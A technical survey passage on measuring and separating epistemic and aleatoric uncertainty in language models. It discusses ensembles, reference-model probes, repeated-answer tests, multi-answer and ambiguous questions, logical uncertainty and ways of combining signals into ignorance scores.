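The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to use an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models that do the same task. Each member gives a probability to every possible answer, and the average of these probabilities is the ensemble's prediction. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

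entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the ensemble members disagree, and it is zero if they all give the same probabilities. Researchers usually treat it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the members' average entropy as the aleatoric part. The reasoning is that separately trained models should agree where the training data is sufficient to determine the probabilities, and differ where it is not.

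Here are two ensembles of two models each, answering a yes-or-no question.

| | Members lean opposite ways | Both members undecided |
|---|---|---|
| First member (yes, no) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second member (yes, no) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average prediction | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

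The 0.47 is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1. Both ensembles have the same total uncertainty, but just over half of it counts as epistemic in the left-hand column and none in the right-hand column.

The right-hand column would suit two models predicting a coin toss, but not two models that never saw the painter's birth date and are asked whether he or she was born before 1850. Both might answer 50%, and the calculation would then label all of their uncertainty aleatoric, although the date is fixed and they just don't know it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that the members' average entropy includes any ignorance they all share. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the members of a standard ensemble differ only because of randomness in training. If they were all trained on the same text and the date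 wasn't in it, none of them will know the date.

### A larger model as the reference

Training several large models is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues compared a small model with a much larger one from the same family in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. A large model can be nearly certain of what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, but not of what follows "Vänern is", which has many. In Wikipedia articles, the tokens that met this test tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms.

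They then trained probes to predict the large model's certainty from the small model's hidden states alone. They used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, so the probe couldn't succeed just by using that entropy. For LLaMA 7B, with LLaMA 65B as the reference, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. The same probe reached 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary debates and a question-and-answer site, none of which were in its training data.

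The main test left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately certain, and included equal numbers of the two remaining kinds. Putting the moderate cases back lowered the AUROC to about 0.83. Another version of the probe predicted the large model's entropy as a number, on text where tokens of the epistemic kind are rare, and found at most 27% of them.

The labels are a bigger problem for measuring ignorance. When neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain, so the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge cause errors of this kind. The large model may also be more certain because it calculates better. If the next token is a digit in a product, the small model may have every fact it needs, but the method would still label its uncertainty epistemic.

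In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how far a model's probabilities are from those of a larger reference model. For the larger public models they tested, disagreement between separately trained models predicted this distance better than either entropy or a probe like the one above, so a real ensemble may be worth the extra computation. But the comparison still uses a larger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B, as a substitute for the true probabilities.

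### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Another group of substitutes needs only the model being studied. These methods assume that a model will follow the prompt's suggestion unless it already has the relevant fact.

Ahdritz and colleagues first showed that a network can learn this behaviour. They trained a small language model on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Half the question types had fixed answers, which the model could memorise, and the other half got a new random answer every time. When the researchers put an answer in the prompt, the model copied it for questions with fixed answers, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for those with random answers.

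They then tried the same method on real text. They placed each of the small model's most probable next tokens in the prompt after a copy of the text, and checked how certain the model became. For LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 30B as the reference, this separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for ordinary entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, where the AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than ordinary entropy.

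Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a version for whole answers, also in 2024. Sharma and David (2025) describe how it works in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. The model answers a question, then answers again with its earlier answer added to the prompt. The score is the mutual information between successive answers, so it is high when the new answer depends heavily on the previous one.

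For example, suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two birth years for the painter. Prompts containing different years take the place of different ensemble members. If the model repeats whichever year is in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as for the two ensemble members that leaned opposite ways. If it still splits its answers evenly whatever the prompt contains, the mutual information is zero.

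The test assumes that a model accepts what it reads because it lacks the fact, but training can also make a model more or less willing to do so. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments with false documents, in more than half the cases where a model accepted a false answer about a famous subject, it had known the right one.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also consider the test's assumptions unrealistic. They tried the test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, along with two other methods, semantic entropy and the mutual information of an ensemble of the three models. The table shows the range of scores across the six versions. Each score can be read like an AUROC, as the chance that, given two questions, a method gives the higher value to the one where the model's answers are further from the truth.

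| | TriviaQA (one right answer) | Questions based on MAQA (several) | Questions based on AmbigQA (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated-answer test | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The repeated-answer test was designed for questions with several right answers, but it did no better on them than semantic entropy, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble did well on questions with one right answer but performed close to chance on the MAQA questions.

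### Questions with several right answers

One MAQA question is to name an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A well-informed model might give each answer a third of the time, so its entropy would be 1.58 bits. If three models each always gave a different one of these answers, their mutual information would also be 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three models, even though none of them would be wrong.

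Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question has several right answers, no formula based only on a model's answer probabilities can tell variety among those answers from the model's error. Any given set of probabilities could match the true distribution of answers exactly or be far from it. When a question has only one right answer, spreading probability over several answers takes some away from the right one, which is why entropy works on TriviaQA.

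However, their near-chance results are partly due to how they define the truth. They estimated the correct probabilities by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer (31 times for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen), then measured how far the model's probabilities were from these. A model that always answers "oxygen" would be very far from them, but it knows an essential component of the fire triangle. The results therefore show that the methods can't detect a mismatch with Wikipedia's frequencies, which is not the same as missing knowledge.

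*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) accepts any right answer and finds a smaller decline. Its 539 sets each contain three versions of the same question. One version has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several. The third replaces key details with vague expressions, so nobody could answer it without asking what it means.

The study tested 16 uncertainty methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. It scored them by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards the most uncertain ones. A score of 0 means the method does no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it does as well as discarding the wrong answers first. The scores reported here are averages over the five models.

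| | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value when questions had several right answers, but was still useful. Stated confidence lost more than half, although this varied a lot between models. Some methods did slightly better on questions with several answers, including 7 of the 16 for Qwen2.5 14B and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

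### Unclear questions

Ambiguity is a separate cause of spread, because a question that can be read in different ways can have different answers. The user can remove this uncertainty by explaining what they meant, so it is not strictly aleatoric, but the missing information was never supposed to be in the model's weights.

Ambiguous questions often produce less spread in a model's answers than one would expect. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong for lack of knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* treats this as a failure, which it is for a system that has to decide which answers to trust. But low uncertainty may be right for an ignorance score, because a vague question doesn't show that the model lacks any fact. A score that rises because a question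 has several right answers is a more serious problem, since it would indicate ignorance when the model knows all of them.

Unclear questions complicate tests of an ignorance score. If the model picks one reading and the answer key uses another, the answer counts as wrong and may be taken as a sign of missing knowledge. Researchers can remove such questions or label them separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that detects ambiguous questions. Adding its output to the usual uncertainty measures improved error prediction across all the models and data sets tested, and its labels often worked as well as those supplied with the data sets. The improvement suggests that the uncertainty measures, even in combination, had not captured the ambiguity.

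### Uncertainty about a calculation

A model can be uncertain for two different reasons even when a question has a clear meaning and one right answer. The product 473,816 × 29,154 is always 13,813,631,664, and no fact is missing, so if a model gives several different products, its uncertainty fits neither category defined above.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's uncertainty over a hard calculation is epistemic or aleatoric. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as coming from a model's "inability or lack of knowledge", which would include a failed calculation. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible difficulty of the task, which would include at least some hard calculations. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude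 for language models.

Philosophers and mathematicians call this kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. The idea is older than the discussion of language models. *It's all in your head* (2026) quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who distinguished not knowing the laws that govern something from knowing them but being unable to do the calculations.

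Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the second case. If one statement follows logically from another, it must be at least as probable. The product follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the rules must be certain of the product, however long it would take to work out. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a perfect Bayesian reasoner can't be uncertain about logical facts. A language model that gives the right product a probability of 30% breaks this rule, as does a person who hasn't calculated it yet.

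*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a partial solution. It describes a slow process that proves one theorem after another, and a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements before the proofs arrive. A good reasoner learns from patterns in the theorems already proved, so it gives high probabilities to statements that the process will later prove and low ones to those it will refute. This is a theory of how an ideal reasoner should handle logical uncertainty, and it doesn't provide a way to measure the logical part of a language model's uncertainty. It does show that a reasoner can be sensibly uncertain even when it has all the relevant information about the world.

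### From a high epistemic estimate to ignorance

Logical uncertainty matters here because people may take a high epistemic estimate, such as one from an ensemble that includes the focal model, to mean that the model lacks a fact.

1. If the mutual information is high, the ensemble's average prediction is far from the truth.
2. If the average prediction is far from the truth, so is the focal model's own prediction.
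3. If the focal model's prediction is far from the truth, the model lacks a fact that the question requires.

Inferring error from mutual information is sound for questions with one right answer, because mutual information can't exceed total entropy, and high entropy limits how much probability any single answer can have. In the example with 0.53 bits and two possible answers, the average prediction can give the right answer a probability of at most about 88%. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for every question with one right answer. The inference fails when a question has several right answers, as the fire triangle shows. Users sometimes don't know in advance how many right answers a question has, but questions about birth years and capitals rarely cause any doubt, and researchers can choose their test questions.

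Inferring the focal model's ignorance from disagreement in the ensemble is much less secure. When one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, one of them is mostly right. If that one is the focal model, the high estimate may well reflect the other model's mistake rather than the focal model's ignorance. Disagreement can still be useful. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that it can flag confident errors that a single model's samples miss. An estimate that uses only the focal model, such as the repeated-answer test, avoids the problem of other models' mistakes, but its result depends on how easily repetition changes that model's answer.

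The last step fails because of calculations. The usual measure of a model's distance from the truth is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. If that probability is 30%, the distance is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits, whether the answer is the product of two numbers or a person's birthday.

The model can derive the product from what it already has stored, but it can't derive the painter's birth year. This difference remains even if a defender of the argument counts the product as a fact the model lacks, which in a sense it is, since no model is likely to have memorised it.

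A better reply is that a reliable method of multiplication is also a kind of knowledge, and a model that keeps dropping the carried digits hasn't fully learned it. More training could reduce its uncertainty, so the uncertainty is epistemic under the usual definition. This seems right, but it means that "epistemic" covers both missing facts and poor processing, so a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty would no longer show that the model is missing facts.

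The evidence suggests that epistemic estimates often rise on hard calculations in practice. Sharma and David asked two language models for a program that counts passengers over 60, and told them that characters 12 and 13 of each passenger's record gave the age. One of them, an older 6-billion-parameter model, wrote three programs, which looked for the age in characters 1–3, 6–7 and 2–4. The code version of the repeated-answer test rated this model as highly uncertain, even though the prompt gave the correct positions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that separately trained models disagreed more on chess games and formal mathematical proofs than on ordinary web text. Some of that disagreement may come from unfamiliar notation, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of hard calculations.

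Grünefeld and colleagues used the size of the gradient to estimate how much a model's probabilities would change if its weights were slightly different. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and on short logic puzzles, which require little factual knowledge. Compared with correct solutions, solutions with wrong final answers had higher estimates for the steps of working but lower estimates for the final answer. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training, but note that the approximation behind the estimates can't be strictly verified.

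So the same method can give opposite results depending on whether it is applied to the reasoning steps or the final answer. An ignorance score based on the steps would be wrongly high on many of these problems. Scoring only the final answer would avoid this error, but it might miss the ignorance of a model that confidently gives a familiar but wrong birth year.

A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore reasonable evidence that the model lacks a fact when the question is clear, has one right answer and needs almost no processing, and when the estimate describes that model itself. For other questions, one could give the model either the relevant fact or a calculator and see which removes the uncertainty.

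## Combining signals into one score

An obscure date and a hard calculation can produce the same disagreement among a model's answers, but the model should be less likely to recognise a person whose birth date it lacks, and a calculation usually takes more writing. A composite score can use these differences if it is high for the combination of signals typical of a missing fact. Most published scores are high for any combination typical of a wrong answer.

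### How to build a score

1. Orient the signals, so that a higher value always points towards ignorance. A familiarity of 0.9 becomes an unfamiliarity of 0.1, for example.
2. Put the signals on a common scale. Disagreement runs from 0 to 1, but an answer can have thousands of tokens, so length would dominate a plain sum. One remedy is to subtract the signal's mean over a reference set of questions and divide by its standard deviation. A standardised value of 1.5 is then one and a half standard deviations above average.
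3. Choose a rule for combining the signals, such as a sum, a product or a series of tests.
4. Choose the weights by hand or fit them to questions with known labels.
5. Set a threshold above which the system searches for the fact or declines to answer.

The reference set in step 2 affects the result. A 200-token answer is long for trivia but short for competition mathematics, so its standardised length could be 1.5 against a trivia reference set and −0.5 against a mathematics one.

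Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, follow much the same steps, but their scores measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They convert semantic entropy by dividing it by its highest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. In Mudgal's example, where five answers had an entropy of 1.92 bits out of a possible 2.32, the confidence would be 1 − 1.92/2.32, or 0.17. The final score is a weighted average of the signals. *UQLM* (2025) describes the accompanying software, which lets users keep the default weights, set their own or tune them on graded answers. If the user doesn't choose any signals, the software averages three: how often the samples match the answer exactly, how rarely they contradict it, and the model's own judgement of whether the answer is correct.

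Some signals need more than rescaling before they can be combined. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DiNCo, a method that asks a model for its confidence in several competing answers. If the model is 80% confident in each of two birth years for the same person, at least one figure is too high. DiNCo therefore uses the model's confidence in the competing answers to adjust its confidence in the best one, then combines the result with a measure of consistency.

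### Weighting an obscure date against a hard calculation

Suppose a model answers two questions, and the three signals have the standardised values below.

| | Disagreement | Unfamiliarity | Length | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.5, 1 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure date | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hard calculation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, the calculation's length offsets its familiar subject, so the two questions get the same score. The second set of weights relies mainly on unfamiliarity and subtracts length. The date question then scores 0.75 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 2.5 and the calculation scores 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.5, so a threshold of 1 would separate them.

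The negative weight on length is risky because reasoning models also write more when they lack a fact. If the model thinks at length about the obscure date, the standardised length might rise from −0.5 to 1.5, which would lower the score to 1.5. The score would still be above the threshold, but only because the subject is unfamiliar.

An obscure fact about a famous person is a harder case. If a reasoning model gives long and inconsistent answers about one of Napoleon's minor officials, it may still recognise the question's subject, Napoleon. The three values could be 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, the same as for the calculation. No choice of weights can separate two questions with identical signals, so this case needs another signal, preferably one that responds to the particular fact.

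Leaving length out would give the date a score of 2.25 and the calculation 0.25. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 2, but it would no longer depend on how much the model writes. Leaving length out seems better for reasoning models, and subtracting it makes more sense for models that answer directly.

### What the weights learn

Researchers often fit weights with logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a linear probe but takes the signals as input instead of the model's internal activity. The fitted weights are the ones that best predict a chosen outcome, so what the score measures depends on that outcome. If the outcome is a wrong answer, the obscure date and a failed calculation are both positive cases, and length will probably get a positive weight because long calculations often go wrong. The score measures ignorance only if the outcome is a missing fact. The failed calculation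 is then a negative case, and the weight on length should fall, perhaps below zero.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) ran the broadest test of fitted combinations in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, fitting every combination to correctness. They compared logistic regression, a weighted average and two methods based on decision trees, using two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings. They picked the best single signal using the test answers, which favours the single signal, but they also reported the best of the four combining rules in each setting, which favours the combinations.

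These are some of the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Short facts (SimpleQA), best signal | Short facts, best combination | Mathematics (OpenR1-Math), best signal | Mathematics, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.902 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.898 |
| GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.784 | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.778 |

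Combining signals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.039 in mathematics and 0.017 on short facts. Many of the mathematical errors must come from processing, so better error detection in mathematics does not show that a score has become better at detecting missing facts.

Chauhan and colleagues also fitted the combinations on one set of questions and tested them on another from the same domain. The combinations beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases. They didn't test weights fitted on mathematics questions on factual ones, or the reverse. That would be a useful test, because weights that depend on answer length or other signs of a hard calculation should transfer badly.

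Fitted weights can also reflect a task's format. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on seven data sets with Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models, the newest being GPT-5.4. On SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage and is usually only a few words long, answer length was the strongest sign of an error. The researchers suspect that this is due to the task's format. A long answer may just mean that the model didn't copy out the right phrase.

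Some methods also restrict the weights. Bouchard and Chauhan don't allow negative weights, so a user who wants length to count against ignorance has to reverse it in step 1, before fitting. They also report that logistic regression did worse than most of the signals it combined, but in a later study Chauhan and colleagues recommend it as the best balance of performance and stability. The later study used newer models and many more signals, and it isn't clear which change explains the different result. In that study, logistic regression often needed only 100 to 300 graded answers.

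### Equal weights and double counting

Equal weights are often good enough for predicting errors. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's stated confidence with the share of samples that agree with its most common answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. The table shows the average AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

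| | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both signals, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both were nonzero.

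Combining confidence and agreement helped most when the two signals were least correlated. As Del and colleagues drew more samples, the two ranked the questions more alike, and combining them helped less. Chauhan and colleagues combined six token-probability signals, but the combination beat the best single signal in only 11 of 20 settings, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the signals.

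Adding correlated signals can make a combined score worse, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose one question has a disagreement of 1.5 and an unfamiliarity of −0.5, as the hard calculation did. On another, the model repeats the same wrong date for an obscure person, so disagreement is −0.5 and unfamiliarity is 1.5. With equal weights, both questions score 1. Now suppose someone measures disagreement in three ways (for instance, by semantic entropy, exact matches and similarity of wording) and all three give the same value for each question. The calculation then scores 3 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the date question scores 3 × (−0.5) + 1.5 = 0.

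Logistic regression can correct for this by sharing the weight among similar signals, but the individual weights are then hard to interpret. If two signals are nearly identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same scores as weights of 3 and −2, so a negative weight isn't evidence that the signal falls when the model lacks knowledge. It is simpler to average the different measures of disagreement first and treat the average as one signal.

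### Products, staged tests and masking

A product of signals is high only if all of them are fairly high, whereas in a sum a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another. With signals between 0 and 1, a question about an obscure date with a disagreement of 0.8 and an unfamiliarity of 0.9 scores 0.72, and a calculation with the same disagreement but an unfamiliarity of 0.1 scores 0.08. An ignorance score should be high for the date and low for the calculation, and the product achieves this without any fitting. Standardised values don't work in a product, because two negative values would give a positive one.

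When signals are multiplied, one value near zero can hide the others. If the model gives the same wrong date for a person every time, the disagreement is 0, so the product is 0 no matter how obscure the person is.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) introduced CoCoA, a product of this kind. CoCoA multiplies the improbability of an answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and other samples. Both factors come from the model's own behaviour, so CoCoA doesn't separately measure familiarity or processing demand. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may be too slow when speed is critical, because it requires repeated sampling and comparison.

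Masking is common. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions with hallucinated answers and found that the share where all ten samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples have the same meaning.

The researchers tried to avoid this with a staged test called Gated. If the samples have more than one meaning, the score is their semantic entropy. If they all mean the same thing, the score comes from a classifier that uses the token probabilities, so the token signal still counts when semantic entropy is zero. However, the method then compares entropies with probabilities, which aren't guaranteed to be on the same scale. For example, ten answers split nine to one have an entropy of 0.33 in natural units, while ten matching answers might get a failure probability of 0.6.

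An alternative called Stacked uses the same logistic regression on all the signals for every question. It had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and data set, compared with seven for CoCoA and three for Gated. The margins were often small, and on every data set the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

Masking can also occur when signals are added. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds token entropy to the variation in confidence between samples. That variation is occasionally so large that the entropy barely affects the score. Replacing each value with its rank among the reference questions would limit this effect.

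A combined score can't recover information that none of its signals contain. Of the hallucinated answers that the models gave consistently, 21% to 56%, depending on the data set, had a lower TopK score than the typical non-hallucinated answer. Detecting those errors requires something other than the model's own samples and token probabilities.

### Adding the answers of other models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* combines how much one model's answers vary with how much they differ from other models' answers. The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks including factual questions, translation, summarisation and school arithmetic.

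Let *S* be the average similarity between the focal model's own answers, and *C* the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The score has two parts:

- self-inconsistency = 1 − *S*
- cross-model disagreement = *S* − *C*

The study calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and adds them to get the total. But *S* cancels, so the total is 1 − *C*, which measures only how much one model's answers differ from the other models' answers. If a model always repeats one answer (*S* = 1) and its similarity to the other models' answers, *C*, is 0.3, the parts are 0 and 0.7. If its own answers have a similarity of only 0.5 and *C* is still 0.3, the parts are 0.5 and 0.2. The total is 0.7 in both cases.

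With the same total number of samples, that signal predicted errors with a higher average AUROC than self-inconsistency on every task. The gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were smaller on the arithmetic problems.

The most relevant test covered confident answers, defined as the 5% with the lowest self-inconsistency in the pooled data sets. Among these, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Across three equal groups of all the answers, the difference was largest in the most consistent group and weakened as self-inconsistency rose.

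This result is a good argument against consulting another model only when self-inconsistency is moderate, as an earlier method by Xue and colleagues does. That method accepts the most consistent answers without a check, even though the check seems most useful for those answers. However, the pooled test mixes very different tasks. The models were right more than 90% of the time in translation, where their answers also tended to be alike, and did much worse in summarisation, where good answers can differ. Some of the difference in disagreement may therefore come from the task rather than from errors on similar questions.

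In the same study, cross-model disagreement had a higher AUROC on data sets where the models answered the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across data sets) and a lower one where they succeeded on different questions (−0.72). If each model knows different facts, the other models' wrong answers raise the disagreement score even when the focal model is right. The researchers also say that disagreement rises on intrinsically hard questions. A high score can therefore mean that the focal model lacks a fact, that the others do, or that the question is hard for all of them.

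### Making room for answers nobody sampled

Another way to stop semantic entropy from masking uncertainty is to account for answers that didn't turn up in the sample. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining the probabilities of the sampled meanings with the probability left over.

The example question is whose coronation William Walton wrote *Crown Imperial* for. The sampled answers fall into four groups, with two possible sets of probabilities.

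| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answers not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.55 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 1.83 bits | 2.20 bits |

Semantic entropy rescales the sampled probabilities to add up to 1. They become 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both cases, so the leftover probability disappears.

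The evidential version keeps the leftover probability and divides it equally among five possibilities: the three named monarchs, any other Queen Elizabeth, and anything else. It also splits the probability of the vague answer "Queen Elizabeth" equally between the two possibilities it could refer to. In the first case, George VI gets 0.5 + 0.2/5 = 0.54 and Elizabeth II gets 0.1 + 0.1/2 + 0.2/5 = 0.19. The score is the entropy of the resulting five probabilities.

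The evidential version of semantic entropy can help when all the samples agree. Falcon-40B-Instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a character by Wilkie Collins, and correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a planet reflects light. Semantic entropy was 0 for both questions, while the evidential version was 0.47 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one.

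The researchers ran 40 experiments, with ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and four data sets. Their method beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than not, usually by a small margin. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues call the leftover probability "total ignorance", but the term refers to what an observer doesn't know about the model's possible answers, not to a fact missing from the weights. A model that knows how to multiply but makes a different slip each time could leave as much probability unsampled as one guessing a birth year. For Llama 2 7B, their method predicted errors best on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, with an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.773 to 0.832 on the three sets of mostly factual questions.

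The method also requires token probabilities and short answers. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so they leave more probability unaccounted for even when the model is sure of the content. This could reintroduce length into an ignorance score with an unintended positive weight.

### Two axes instead of one number

Adding or multiplying the signals hides whether a high score came from disagreement or unfamiliarity. A two-axis rule keeps two measurements separate and uses them to sort questions into groups. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question and uses the following groups.

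| | All six answers have the same meaning | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | Has knowledge, honest | Has knowledge, not honest |
| None is correct | Lacks knowledge, honest | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

The columns depend on whether semantic entropy is zero. The rows depend on the share of samples that match the correct answer. The researchers call this share consistency, but it is accuracy, and computing it requires knowing that answer. So the four states can be used to label training questions, but not to score new questions whose answers are unknown.

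"Honest" is also a strange name for the first column. A model that gives the same wrong birth year six times counts as honest about its lack of knowledge, although it never answers "I don't know".

The evidence for the rows is also weak. If a model has the same chance of success on every attempt, six failures in six attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level. Dong and colleagues also used a low sampling temperature, which makes less likely answers rarer. So some questions in the bottom row are probably about facts the model can recall.

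The two axes don't separate ignorance from processing demand. If a model gives six different wrong birth years for the painter and six different wrong products for the multiplication, both questions go in the bottom right-hand cell. This matters less for FAITH itself, because its training questions mostly ask for short facts.

Dong and colleagues use the states to train a model. They add a description of the state to each question and reward the model based on both the correctness of the answer and the state. Another model then uses Wikipedia passages to correct the answers. In tests similar to the training data, the full system with Llama 3 8B correctly answered 74% of the questions it counted as known. This shows that the system is useful, but it doesn't test whether the states are right. For new questions, a separate model predicts the state from the wording alone, so it may just learn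 what kinds of question the first model tends to get wrong.

*Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy and average token uncertainty to sort questions into mastered, confused and missing knowledge. The model itself is given both measurements and assigns each question to a group. The method then creates training material for each group, with basic facts for missing knowledge and simpler sub-questions for confused knowledge. Matching the remedy to the cause is sensible, but two of the three training sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, require the model to combine facts. A model that has all the facts but combines them badly could have low accuracy and high uncertainty, and the method would then treat the facts as missing.

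A rule better suited to telling ignorance from difficulty would sort questions on two axes, disagreement and unfamiliarity. High disagreement about an unfamiliar subject would suggest that the model is missing a fact. If the subject is familiar, high disagreement would need a further check, such as asking the model for a simpler fact or giving it a calculator. Unlike FAITH's states, these groups can be assigned without knowing the correct answer.

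### Structured Ignorance Certificates

A composite score can also serve as a training reward. In *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (June 2026), Sahoo trained Qwen3-14B to respond to difficult questions with a certificate instead of an answer. The certificate, which must be in JSON, describes the gap in the model's knowledge, lists the concepts needed to fill it, suggests a search query and gives a confidence that the model is ignorant.

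The reward for a valid certificate is

*R* = 0.5 × query overlap + 0.3 × min(1, number of concepts / 3) + 0.2

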